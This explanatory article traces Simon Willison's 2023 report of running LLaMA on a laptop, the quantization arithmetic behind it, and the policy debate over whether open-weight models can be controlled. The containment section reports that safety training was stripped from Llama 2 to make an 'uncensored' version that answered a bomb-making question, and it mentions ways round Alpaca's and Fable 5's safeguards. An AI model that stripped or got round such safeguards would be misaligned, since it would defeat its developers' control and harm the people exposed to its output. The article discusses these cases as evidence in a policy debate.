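# Simon Willison's "Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment" and the spread of open-weight models

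## The March 2023 post and how LLaMA came to run on a laptop

On 11 March 2023, the programmer Simon Willison reported in his blog post *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he had used his own laptop to run a language model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3. Willison co-created Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. He works independently, and his long-running blog has dealt largely with language models since 2022.

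A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The numbers it learns in training are its weights, or parameters, and anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and offered a hosted model, which users could reach only through a website or programming interface. This let the company filter, log and refuse requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, regardless of the licence terms or whether the developer publishes the training data. A local model runs on the user's own hardware, such as a laptop or phone. Many open-weight models are far too large to run on such devices, and frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, have mostly been hosted. The post matters mainly for what it implies about containment, which here means a developer's or government's control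 over who uses a model and for what, not the confinement of an AI that tries to escape.

### The comparison in the title

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that turns a written description into a picture. Its backers released the weights in August 2022, when rivals such as DALL-E and Midjourney were hosted services. The release let people make images on their own machines and let developers, as Willison put it, "mess around with the guts" of the system. By March 2023 he thought that one add-on, ControlNet, had put Stable Diffusion ahead of both rivals. The title is therefore a claim about pace, since improvements no longer have to come from the original developer once outsiders have the weights.

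Language models had not yet had that moment. Willison wrote that even someone who obtained GPT-3's weights would have needed several A100-class data-centre graphics chips (GPUs), at more than $8,000 each. Researchers had released dozens of open language models over the previous few years, but in his view none was easy to run on his own hardware, large enough to be useful (ideally a match for GPT-3), and open enough for people to tinker with, all at once. Meta's LLaMA and a program called llama.cpp changed this, although LLaMA was open more in practice than in law.

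### From approved researchers to a phone in seventeen days

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, usually written 7B, 13B and so on. It licensed them for noncommercial research and promised case-by-case access to academics and to researchers in government, civil society and industry (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). In a note that day, *24th February 2023*, Willison (2023) highlighted Meta's claim that the 13B model could run on a single GPU, which was far less hardware than GPT-3 needed but still not a laptop.

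The weights leaked about a week later, when a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link for peer-to-peer download. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Somebody then proposed adding the download link to Meta's own LLaMA code repository. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first public one of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". It also appeared to be sending takedown requests to sites that carried copies. In a letter to Meta that June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks. Meta had let approved researchers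 download the model instead of keeping it on central servers, and in the senators' view it should have known that the files would spread.

Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, put llama.cpp on the code-sharing site GitHub on 10 March. He had earlier rewritten OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in C++, and he now did the same for the code that runs LLaMA. The program needed no other software libraries, ran on a computer's main processor with routines tuned for Apple's chips, and shrank the weights to about 4 bits each. In the project's introductory file, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, Gerganov wrote, "This was hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly." In the first version of that file, he warned that the text usually fell apart after 30 or 40 tokens. Before midnight he had posted a notice that he had fixed a bug behind garbage output (Gerganov, 2023).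 His next sample run produced some 500 tokens at 61 milliseconds each, or about 16 tokens per second.

Willison's working notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, are timestamped a little over nine hours after the earliest file in Gerganov's repository. The full set of four models was a 240 GB download. One script converted the 13 GB file for the 7B model into llama.cpp's format, a second shrank it to 3.9 GB, and a single command then ran it on a prompt. Willison had the 7B model working that night and the 13B model the next morning, and he published the post the same day. He had expected to wait several more years for this. A laptop with 64 GB of memory was expensive, though the shrunken files needed only a fraction of that memory.

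Others soon showed that the model could at least run on much cheaper hardware. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token. On 13 March Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds a short paragraph of 100 tokens takes 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone, compared with six seconds on Gerganov's MacBook. Gerganov's program had allocated about 4.5 GB of memory for the same model, more than the Pi had, so the Pi was presumably moving weights between memory and storage.

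### Why 4-bit weights take up 5 bits

LLaMA's weights came as 16-bit numbers, or two bytes each. The 7B model has about 6.74 billion of them, so it takes up 13.48 GB. Willison (2023) gave that figure in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, two days after the first post. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes less memory but loses some quality. At exactly 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the 7B model would take 3.37 GB. The actual file took about 4.2 GB because of how llama.cpp recovers usable weights from so few bits.

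Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program splits the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale factor, a step size based on the largest weight in the block, as *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices* (2025) explains. It divides each weight by the step and stores the result, rounded to a whole number. To run the model, it multiplies each stored number by the step. In the code as of May 2023, the whole numbers run from −8 to 7, so if the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.40, the step is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 is then 2.4 steps, which rounds to 2, so the program reads it back as 0.10.

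With one step size for the whole model, a single outlying weight would make the rounding coarse everywhere. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), this is why smaller blocks often give better quality for the same nominal number of bits. But each block must also store its scale factor, and in llama.cpp's first format that was a 32-bit number:

(32 weights × 4 bits + 32 bits) ÷ 32 weights = 5 bits per weight

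6.74 billion weights × 5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4.21 GB

Gerganov's log of the first runs lists a model size of 4,017.27 MB. Counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes, as programmers often do, that is 4.21 billion bytes, so the sum comes out almost exactly. The same difference in units accounts for the smaller sizes in Willison's notes:

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits exactly | At 4 bits plus scale factors | Size in Willison's notes |
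|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.74 billion | 13.48 GB | 3.37 GB | 4.21 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB | 8.1 GB | 7.6 GB (two files) |

In May 2023 Gerganov's project, llama.cpp, cut the scale factor to 16 bits in a change titled *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0*. This reduced the format to 4.5 bits per weight, the figure still used in *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025).

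Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its file size, because the program also needs working space. Willison's notes list the 13B model's memory use as about 4 GB, which is hard to reconcile with 7.6 GB of weights. Many later models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They compute faster than their full size suggests, but all the weights still have to be stored.

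Quantization alone would not have made GPT-3 fit on Willison's laptop. At 5 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take up 109 GB, well beyond the laptop's 64 GB of memory. LLaMA's 65B model would take up about 41 GB at the same precision, and Gerganov expected it to fit on a 64 GB MacBook. Getting GPT-3's abilities on a laptop also depended on Meta matching them with a model less than a tenth of the size.

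### Alpaca

The model on Willison's laptop was awkward to use because it only continued text. Given "The first man on the moon was", the 7B model correctly supplied Neil Armstrong, his age and the date. Given a request for pun names for a coffee shop run by otters, it listed cafés named after pairs of other animals, which Willison called "all rubbish". He also could not find a prompt that made it summarise anything. OpenAI had dealt with this problem in GPT-3 by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI used examples of instructions with good answers. Meta had not done this for LLaMA, which Willison called "an enormous usability problem".

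On Monday 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that followed instructions. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used these as samples to prompt an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write more. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to build competing ones, which was one reason the group limited Alpaca to academic research.

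The group found Alpaca's performance "very similar" to that of text-davinci-003, but the evidence was thin. The five student authors compared the two models' answers blind, on an existing set of tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The students were judging their own model on fewer than 200 single exchanges, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca was prone to making things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that a raw model could be turned into one that answers everyday requests passably for a few hundred dollars. One of the group, Tatsunori Hashimoto, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that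 much of the performance came from LLaMA itself, and that the base model remained the bottleneck.

Stanford hosted a public demo with a content filter and a watermark on its output, and took it down on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The group had not released Alpaca's weights, but it had published the training data and recipe. By the end of the month Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, had released Alpaca-LoRA, a spinoff that could run on a Raspberry Pi. Taori and colleagues had already written that people who trained their own versions could get round the demo's safeguards.

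### What "GPT-3 class" rested on

Willison took the phrase from Meta's results. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* that the 13B model beat GPT-3 "on most benchmarks". On the seven common-sense reasoning tests that include a GPT-3 score, the 13B model beat GPT-3 on five and the 7B model on two. By Meta's numbers, the label fits the 13B model, which Willison loaded on the Saturday morning, but the 7B model that ran on the Pi and the phone was somewhat below GPT-3. GPT-3 was also nearly three years old by then and well behind ChatGPT, so matching it did not mean matching the best hosted models of March 2023.

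Meta had tested the models at full precision, and nobody had yet shown that the 4-bit versions were as good. Gerganov wrote in his first notes that he did not know how much quantization affected the text. Willison noted on 13 March that the Stanford group had probably tested the full 13.48 GB model too, and that he had "not yet seen a robust comparison of quality between the two". His own evidence was a handful of prompts. When he asked the 13B model for puns about beavers, it produced a few café names and then kept repeating the word "beaver", though he still considered this an improvement on the otter results.

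The figures that accompanied the May change to llama.cpp had partly answered this by 19 May. They include perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample text, on which lower is better. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised it from 5.91 to 6.16 for the 7B model, about 4 per cent, and from 5.25 to 5.39 for the 13B model, about 2.5 per cent. The 13B model at 4 bits predicted text better than the 7B model at 16 bits, with a file roughly half the size. Perplexity does not measure performance on Meta's benchmarks, and the developers had revised the 4-bit format since March. Still, the loss is small enough that the 13B model probably did stay close to GPT-3 on Willison's laptop, as he had claimed without this evidence.

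Willison expected that, unless Meta relaxed the licence, LLaMA would end up as proof that local language models were feasible, and a later, fully open model would take over for everyday use. He was much more certain that companies like OpenAI had lost the limited control they had over how people used such models. The post also briefly lists likely harms, from spam to automated radicalisation.

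## Willison's argument that released models cannot be controlled, and the replies to it

Willison did not write in the March post that open-weight models are "impossible to contain". That is a paraphrase of several remarks he made there and over the following month, and he never set them out as a formal argument. In order, they amount to this:

1. Copies of the weights have spread, and nobody can call them back. After the LLaMA leak, Willison wrote, "the genie is out of the bottle".
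2. Someone who runs a model locally bypasses the provider's filters. Companies like OpenAI had offered "a thin layer of defence", and now "even those controls are gone".
3. Anyone with the weights can also train them further and change how the model behaves.
4. Other groups can build a similar model from public data, for a sum that many organisations could find.
5. The technology is therefore "not going to be un-invented", and effort should go into finding good uses for it.

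Willison was concerned about people misusing models. He wrote that the one on his laptop was "not an AGI that's going to break free and take over the world" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks). The harms he listed were spam, automated romance scams, trolling and hate speech, fake news and disinformation, and automated radicalisation, which worried him "a lot". He added that the model made things up as easily as it repeated facts and gave no sign of which it was doing.

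Willison sounded less settled a month later. His *Thoughts on AI safety* (Willison, 2023), published on 10 April, reprinted and expanded his comments to the news site VentureBeat. He leaned towards openness, partly because the tools let him take on harder programming projects and partly because control by "just a few giant companies" felt "inherently wrong" to him. But he also asked "What if I'm wrong?" and acknowledged that the risks of misuse might outweigh the benefits of openness. Science fiction aside, he found most of the critics' arguments "entirely correct". He thought regulation might reduce the worst risks, but that laws are hard to get right and AI was moving much faster than any legislature. He planned to keep helping people use the tools well, and hoped he wouldn't "come to regret it".

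A dislike of concentrated power is a reason to want open models, but it is not evidence that control has failed. The claim that control has failed depends on the steps above, some of which are much stronger than others.

### Recalling a model

Released weights have proved hard to withdraw. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, is a critic of open release, but he agrees with Willison on this point. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4Chan, an open model that its creator had fine-tuned to produce hate speech in the style of 4chan. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, eventually took it down, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still freely available elsewhere.

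Unlike released weights, a hosted model can be withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 was three years later. Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of a model called Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to keep users from reaching Mythos's cybersecurity abilities. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen staff. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Late that evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, arguing that the scope of the order left it no choice. Officials had told the company that they acted after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the technique narrow and believed it would draw similar abilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which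 faced no such order. The department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic could switch off a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and could start switching it back on nineteen days later, but Meta had no way to switch off LLaMA. The case also supports Willison's worry about dependence on a few companies, because one letter to one firm was enough to cut off all of those users. Kahn also cites a cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who pointed out that earlier restrictions on software exports, such as those on strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. Encryption programs were files that people could copy, so they resemble LLaMA more than Fable 5.

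### Filters and fine-tuning

People who run a model on their own computers escape the provider's filters. But a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, and the released model keeps that training. LLaMA had no such training when it leaked, which made the loss of control look more complete than it would be with later models. For those models, Willison's argument depends on whether users can undo the training.

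Harris gives evidence that a released model's safety features can be removed. Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and other developers soon posted "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features. One of his undergraduates installed it in 15 minutes on an older MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory. When asked how to build a bomb from household materials, it gave what Harris calls "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers. This is an anecdote, and instructions that are not fully coherent may be of little use. But a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), came to a similar view on the general point. Its *Public Safety* says that safety measures such as adding suitable examples during fine-tuning "do not reliably work" on models with widely available weights.

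Willison had been thinking of people who go further than removing refusals. He told VentureBeat that with a laptop and some additional training "you could potentially train a fascist language model", and said projects on 4chan were already trying to make "anti-woke" ones.

### Building another one for $85,000

If every developer had learned from Meta's leak and guarded its weights better, LLaMA would have been a single leaked model that was soon out of date. Control is lost for good only if other people can make new models and are willing to release them.

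On 17 March 2023, Willison (2023), in *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000*, tried to put a price on the making. Meta's paper gave the computing time for the final training run of each LLaMA model, and friends at Replicate, a company that runs models in the cloud, had told him to reckon on $1 an hour for an A100 chip:

82,432 GPU hours for LLaMA 7B × $1 = $82,432

Fine-tuning in the manner of Alpaca = under $100

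That comes to about $82,500, which he rounded up to $85,000. BLOOM, an open model trained with French government support, had cost an estimated $2 million to $5 million. Willison called his figure "wild speculation" and noted that it assumed a perfect first run. A month later, Willison (2023) described it as "a hypothetical training cost".

The assumption about the first run matters a great deal. Meta estimated that it had used 2,048 of these chips for about five months, which would cost $7.4 million at the same rate. The final runs of all four LLaMA models took 1.77 million GPU hours, or 24 per cent of the estimated total. The rest presumably went on experiments, failed runs and idle time. A group that copied Meta's published recipe could skip some of this, but it would still have to pay for staff and data preparation, which the $85,000 does not include.

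The estimate is also for a model too small to match GPT-3. Matching it took the 13B model, which would cost about $135,000 by the same arithmetic. Only the text for the main training run was public. Alpaca's examples came from an OpenAI model, and Willison himself described them as "of somewhat dubious origin".

Willison was right that training a model of a given ability would get cheaper. By January 2024 he put the minimum for a useful model at around $35,000, while noting that most cost millions. In October 2025, *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) described a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chat model on rented chips at $24 an hour. Four hours of training, or about $100, produces a model that can hold a conversation, and twelve hours, or just under $300, produces one roughly at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The newest models cost far more to train. Harris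 wrote in 2023 that training a highly capable one could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which puts it out of reach for nearly everyone.

Willison answered that "maybe we don't need the cutting-edge for a lot of things". He suspected that any model able to summarise text could also use tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and would then be far more useful than its size suggests. Some misuse doesn't need a cutting-edge model either. A romance scam takes fluent, patient writing, which a cheap model can supply. The argument therefore works well for most of the harms on his 2023 list, but much less well for help with biological weapons, where people fear what only a very capable model could do.

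### The case for more caution

The leak of one model does not oblige anyone to release another. The LLaMA leak did not give anyone the weights of GPT-3. In July 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all still depended on selling access to closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Meta chose to continue towards open release after the leak. In June 2023, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described Meta's plans for a commercial version and Mark Zuckerberg's continued commitment to open models.

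If nobody can recall weights, a developer has reason to take more care over the decision to publish them, because it loses control afterwards. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley made a similar argument in their letter to Zuckerberg of 6 June 2023. They wrote that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, but that a model like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to stop the files spreading, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable or too large to release.

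The senators' evidence of harm was slight. ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators also acknowledged that criminals had already used ChatGPT for malware and phishing, and that open models let outside researchers find flaws and keep a few firms from dominating the field. Their best point, about how much a developer should find out before taking a step it cannot reverse, does not depend on any of this. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, objected to the pressure behind the senators' questions. In R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he called the letter "a threat made to open source" and said that officials and commercial rivals find open source an easy target.

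Harris made the case at greater length that December. He calls such models "unsecured" and describes releasing one as "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society", because the developer cannot monitor users, limit their output or fix a flaw in copies already released. He thinks hundreds or even thousands of armed forces, criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and similar organisations might misuse a model, but only a few of them could train a comparable one. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which governments cannot abolish but try to keep in few hands.

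He wanted a pause on all open releases until removing a model's safety features takes nearly as much effort or money as training a similar model. Registration, licensing, and liability for foreseeable misuse would follow. A model would count as higher risk if it crossed any of several thresholds, including 10 billion weights or a training cost of $100,000. By Willison's figures, LLaMA 7B would have fallen just below both of these thresholds and the 13B model just above them. A dollar threshold is also hard to maintain because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling.

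The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a piece by Harris with much of the same text, "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous". On 17 January 2024, in *Open Source LLMs with Simon Willison*, Willison (2024) dismissed it as "a very poorly considered op-ed". He had discussed it two days earlier on the podcast Oxide and Friends. In the extracts he published from the recording, he restates his objection to concentration rather than answering Harris point by point. He said the technology was "far too important for a small group of companies to completely control", and that he had been nervous when only OpenAI and Anthropic had good models. Now he was "not afraid of that at all", because dozens of organisations had built one.

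Harris had also written that no single entity should act as gatekeeper, so he and Willison are closer than "poorly considered" suggests. Both could be right about how many people can build a good model. If dozens of organisations can and most criminals cannot, then what criminals get depends on what those organisations publish. Willison's argument requires that at least one of them will always publish a good model. That seems likely, especially with capable developers in several countries, but it is a forecast about what companies and governments will choose to do, which the technology does not determine.

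After weights are released, people can still work on limiting harm as well as promoting good uses. Harris also wanted rules for the social networks and messaging services that carry scams and propaganda, and for suppliers of the synthetic DNA that someone would need to make a bioweapon. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* likewise recommends better screening of DNA orders. It argues that, until such defences are in place, openly releasing a model that gives real help with bioweapons would cause a high number of expected deaths. On that view, open release is fine up to some level of dangerous ability. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes a similar tiered approach, which would allow release only when there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks.

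AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against rules like these, saying that they would discourage open development at the frontier and that some bills in Congress would make it a crime even to download an open model. It is hard to control weights after release without enforcing rules against downloaders, which is much more intrusive than regulating a handful of developers.

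### The letters of July 2026

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 22 other companies and organisations signed an open letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories in his 2 August account, *Open letters about AI development*.

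The signatories accept Willison's starting point in almost the same words: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." They add that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still reject prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams looking at an open model will find and fix more of its weaknesses. They also say that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

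Anthropic did not sign. It also holds that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position. He wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop cyberattacks or bioweapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, mainly to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the US. He considers that danger greater than misuse and largely unrelated to whether anyone publishes the weights.

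Amodei disagreed with the letter about who gains from wide access. He wrote that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a good objection because the signatories reasoned from open-source software, where a defender can often publish a fix as soon as somebody finds the flaw. Amodei wanted tests to decide the question for each model, and did not claim to have proved that attackers would win.

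Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics accused Anthropic of shielding its closed models from competition, which Amodei denied. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic's position also allows more restriction than "no ban" might suggest. During the Fable 5 dispute, the company had said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. Combined with mandatory testing, that power could keep a particular open model from being published. Amodei acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might agree on biological weapons, since it has its own reasons to fear them.

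The other dispute was over distillation. The signatories defended it as a common and legitimate technique, which Willison thought was the only surprising part of the letter. Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which in his view let Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. The two positions overlap, because the signatories also object to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and want targeted legal and commercial remedies, and Amodei said he agreed with them on that. But the signatories did not address the hard case of whether breaking a provider's terms of use counts as unlawful.

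Distillation weakens the contrast between hosted and open models, because people can copy some of a hosted model's ability by training another model on its answers, without access to the weights. The provider can still look for suspicious accounts and cut them off, so it keeps some control, though less than the Fable 5 shutdown implies.

Willison's account is mostly a summary, but he agreed in passing that it was reasonable for the signatories to fear government limits on open models "given what happened to Claude Fable 5". He also covered *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. In 2023 Willison had dismissed "science fiction scenarios". Now, discussing the risk that AI research will speed itself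 up under competitive pressure, he wrote that "you can see why people are taking that risk more seriously". That concern falls well short of fearing that a model will break free, but it was not on his original list, which covered scams and propaganda.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open model and expects that lead to last. If closed models turn out safe and open ones dangerous, those months would allow some warning and preparation. The post therefore sees no need for an immediate ban, although it doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. This reasoning depends on the lead staying that long and on someone using the time to prepare.

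## What Willison found by running open-weight models himself, 2023 to 2026

How much control a developer gives up by releasing a model depends partly on what one person can do with the files. Willison has been trying this out since March 2023, mostly on his own laptop, and has written up many individual cases in his posts. He usually downloads a quantized copy of a new model, notes its size, licence and speed, and tries a few prompts.

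In *Web LLM runs the vicuna-7b Large Language Model entirely in your browser*, Willison (2023) describes trying a version of LLaMA in April 2023 that other developers had fine-tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations. It ran inside Chrome at about 15 tokens per second. It got the first moon landing right, but made up a web address when he asked for albums by Cher and answered "Who is Simon Willison?" with "Who is peanut?". It also wrote a JavaScript function that looked convincing but was useless. It summarised some paragraphs from his blog very well, and its names for an otters' coffee shop were at least recognisable as puns. He counted this as a success because he wanted a "calculator for words" and did not much care whether the model knew facts.

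Willison (2025) says he added his best-known test as a joke in October 2024. He asks the model for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG images are written as text commands for shapes and lines, so a model that only writes text can draw them. By 2026 he was also connecting models to coding agents, programs that let a model read files and run commands in a loop. He would then ask how logins worked in Datasette, his open-source data tool.

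Willison's reports are good evidence that something is possible, because a model only has to answer a hard question on his laptop once to show it can be done, and anyone can download the same file and check. They are much weaker evidence that one model is better than another, because he tends to run each prompt once, judges the result by eye, picks the models that interest him, and often publishes within days of a release. His equipment has also changed. By August 2026 he had replaced his 64 GB laptop from 2023 with a 128 GB one, and he also uses a DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer that Nvidia sent him to review.

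### From Llama 2 to a "GPT-4 class" laptop

Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use, and on 1 August 2023 Willison released a plugin for running it on a Mac. By the end of the year he was calling the French company Mistral AI "the most exciting AI research lab" in *LLMs on personal devices*, his index of these posts. Mistral had released two small models under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, but offered a third, much larger one only as a hosted model. In April 2024 he noted that Meta's Llama 3 70B shared fifth place on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The models level with or above it were all closed, while Llama 3 70B could run on a high-end laptop.

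His most useful comparison dates from the end of 2024, because he was still using the same laptop. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) reported that the laptop could "just about" run a GPT-3 class model in March 2023 but had since run two models he considered GPT-4 class, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in November and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in December. He had expected GPT-4's abilities to need a server with one or more $40,000 GPUs. Since the hardware was the same, the whole gain came from better models and better software for running them.

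At 4.5 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 39 GB, and he rarely ran either model because they left so little memory for anything else. The label "GPT-4 class" needs the same caution as "GPT-3 class" did, because he was comparing against the original GPT-4 of March 2023. That model was 21 months old when Llama 3.3 came out and had fallen to around 70th place on the leaderboard.

### Chinese laboratories take over

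On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 was far too large for Willison's laptop, but DeepSeek also published smaller models distilled from it. He tried one with 8 billion weights, which DeepSeek had built on one of Meta's Llama models.

Meta's next release, Llama 4 in April 2025, disappointed Willison. Its two models had 109 billion and 400 billion weights, and he complained that they would not run on his 64 GB Mac even when quantized. At the end of that year he reproduced a ranking of open-weight models in which models from Chinese laboratories held the top five places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came sixth, and Mistral's best entry was well down the list. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, a 12 GB file, ran on his laptop at about 82 tokens per second.

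DeepSeek followed with Pro and Flash versions of V4 in April 2026. In *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, Willison called V4 almost on the frontier at a fraction of the price. By then most of the releases he covered were Chinese. Meta returned on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights in an 18 GB file.

Licences changed over the same period. Meta attached its own conditions to its Llama licences, which Willison called "janky". The Chinese laboratories mostly chose standard open-source terms, with Apache 2.0 for most Qwen models and MIT for DeepSeek and for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Google dropped its extra terms with Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, became stricter. Its Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Willison (2026)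 reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K3 licence, a year later, requires companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. He gave Moonshot credit for calling this "open weight" and never "open source". Terms like these affect companies but do little to stop a scammer who has a copy of the model.

Users also cannot count on every new version being released with open weights. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, but then released the weights for Qwen 3.8 Max. In November Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 as a hosted model and promised to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening".

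### Open weights that do not fit on a laptop

Many of these open-weight models are not local in any ordinary sense. The table compares the sizes Willison recorded, including in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, with the 128 GB of memory in his newer laptop. The last two columns are derived from his figures.

| Model | 2026 release | Weights | File size | Bits per weight | Multiple of 128 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
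| Qwen 3.8 27B | August | 27 billion | 17 GB | 5.0 | 0.13 |
| Muse Glimmer | August | 30 billion | 18.16 GB | 4.8 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July | 304 billion | 167 GB | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 753 billion | 1.51 TB | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 12.2 |

Quantizing GLM-5.2 to 4.5 bits per weight would still leave it at 424 GB. Kimi K3 already averages under 5 bits per weight as published, so quantizing it to that level would shrink it only slightly.

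Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 as a hosted model. Seven providers offered it on the day Moonshot published the weights, most at Moonshot's own price. A user without expensive hardware still depends on a company that could refuse service, but can switch to another provider. Neither Moonshot nor any government can shut the model off by writing to one firm, which is how Fable 5 was shut off.

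Mixture-of-experts models offer a partial way round the memory limit. Most of their weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of these for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion weights but uses about 17 billion per token, or 4 per cent. A program can keep the shared parts in memory and read the selected experts from the laptop's solid-state disk as needed.

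Willison reported that in March 2026 Dan Woods did this on a MacBook with 48 GB of memory. Woods gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a 2023 Apple paper on running models from flash storage and had it do 90 experiments to find the fastest code. The model's shared parts took up 5.5 GB of memory. Woods stored the experts at 2 bits per weight, shrinking the files to 120 GB, and cut the number of experts per token from ten to four. The model ran at more than 5.5 tokens per second.

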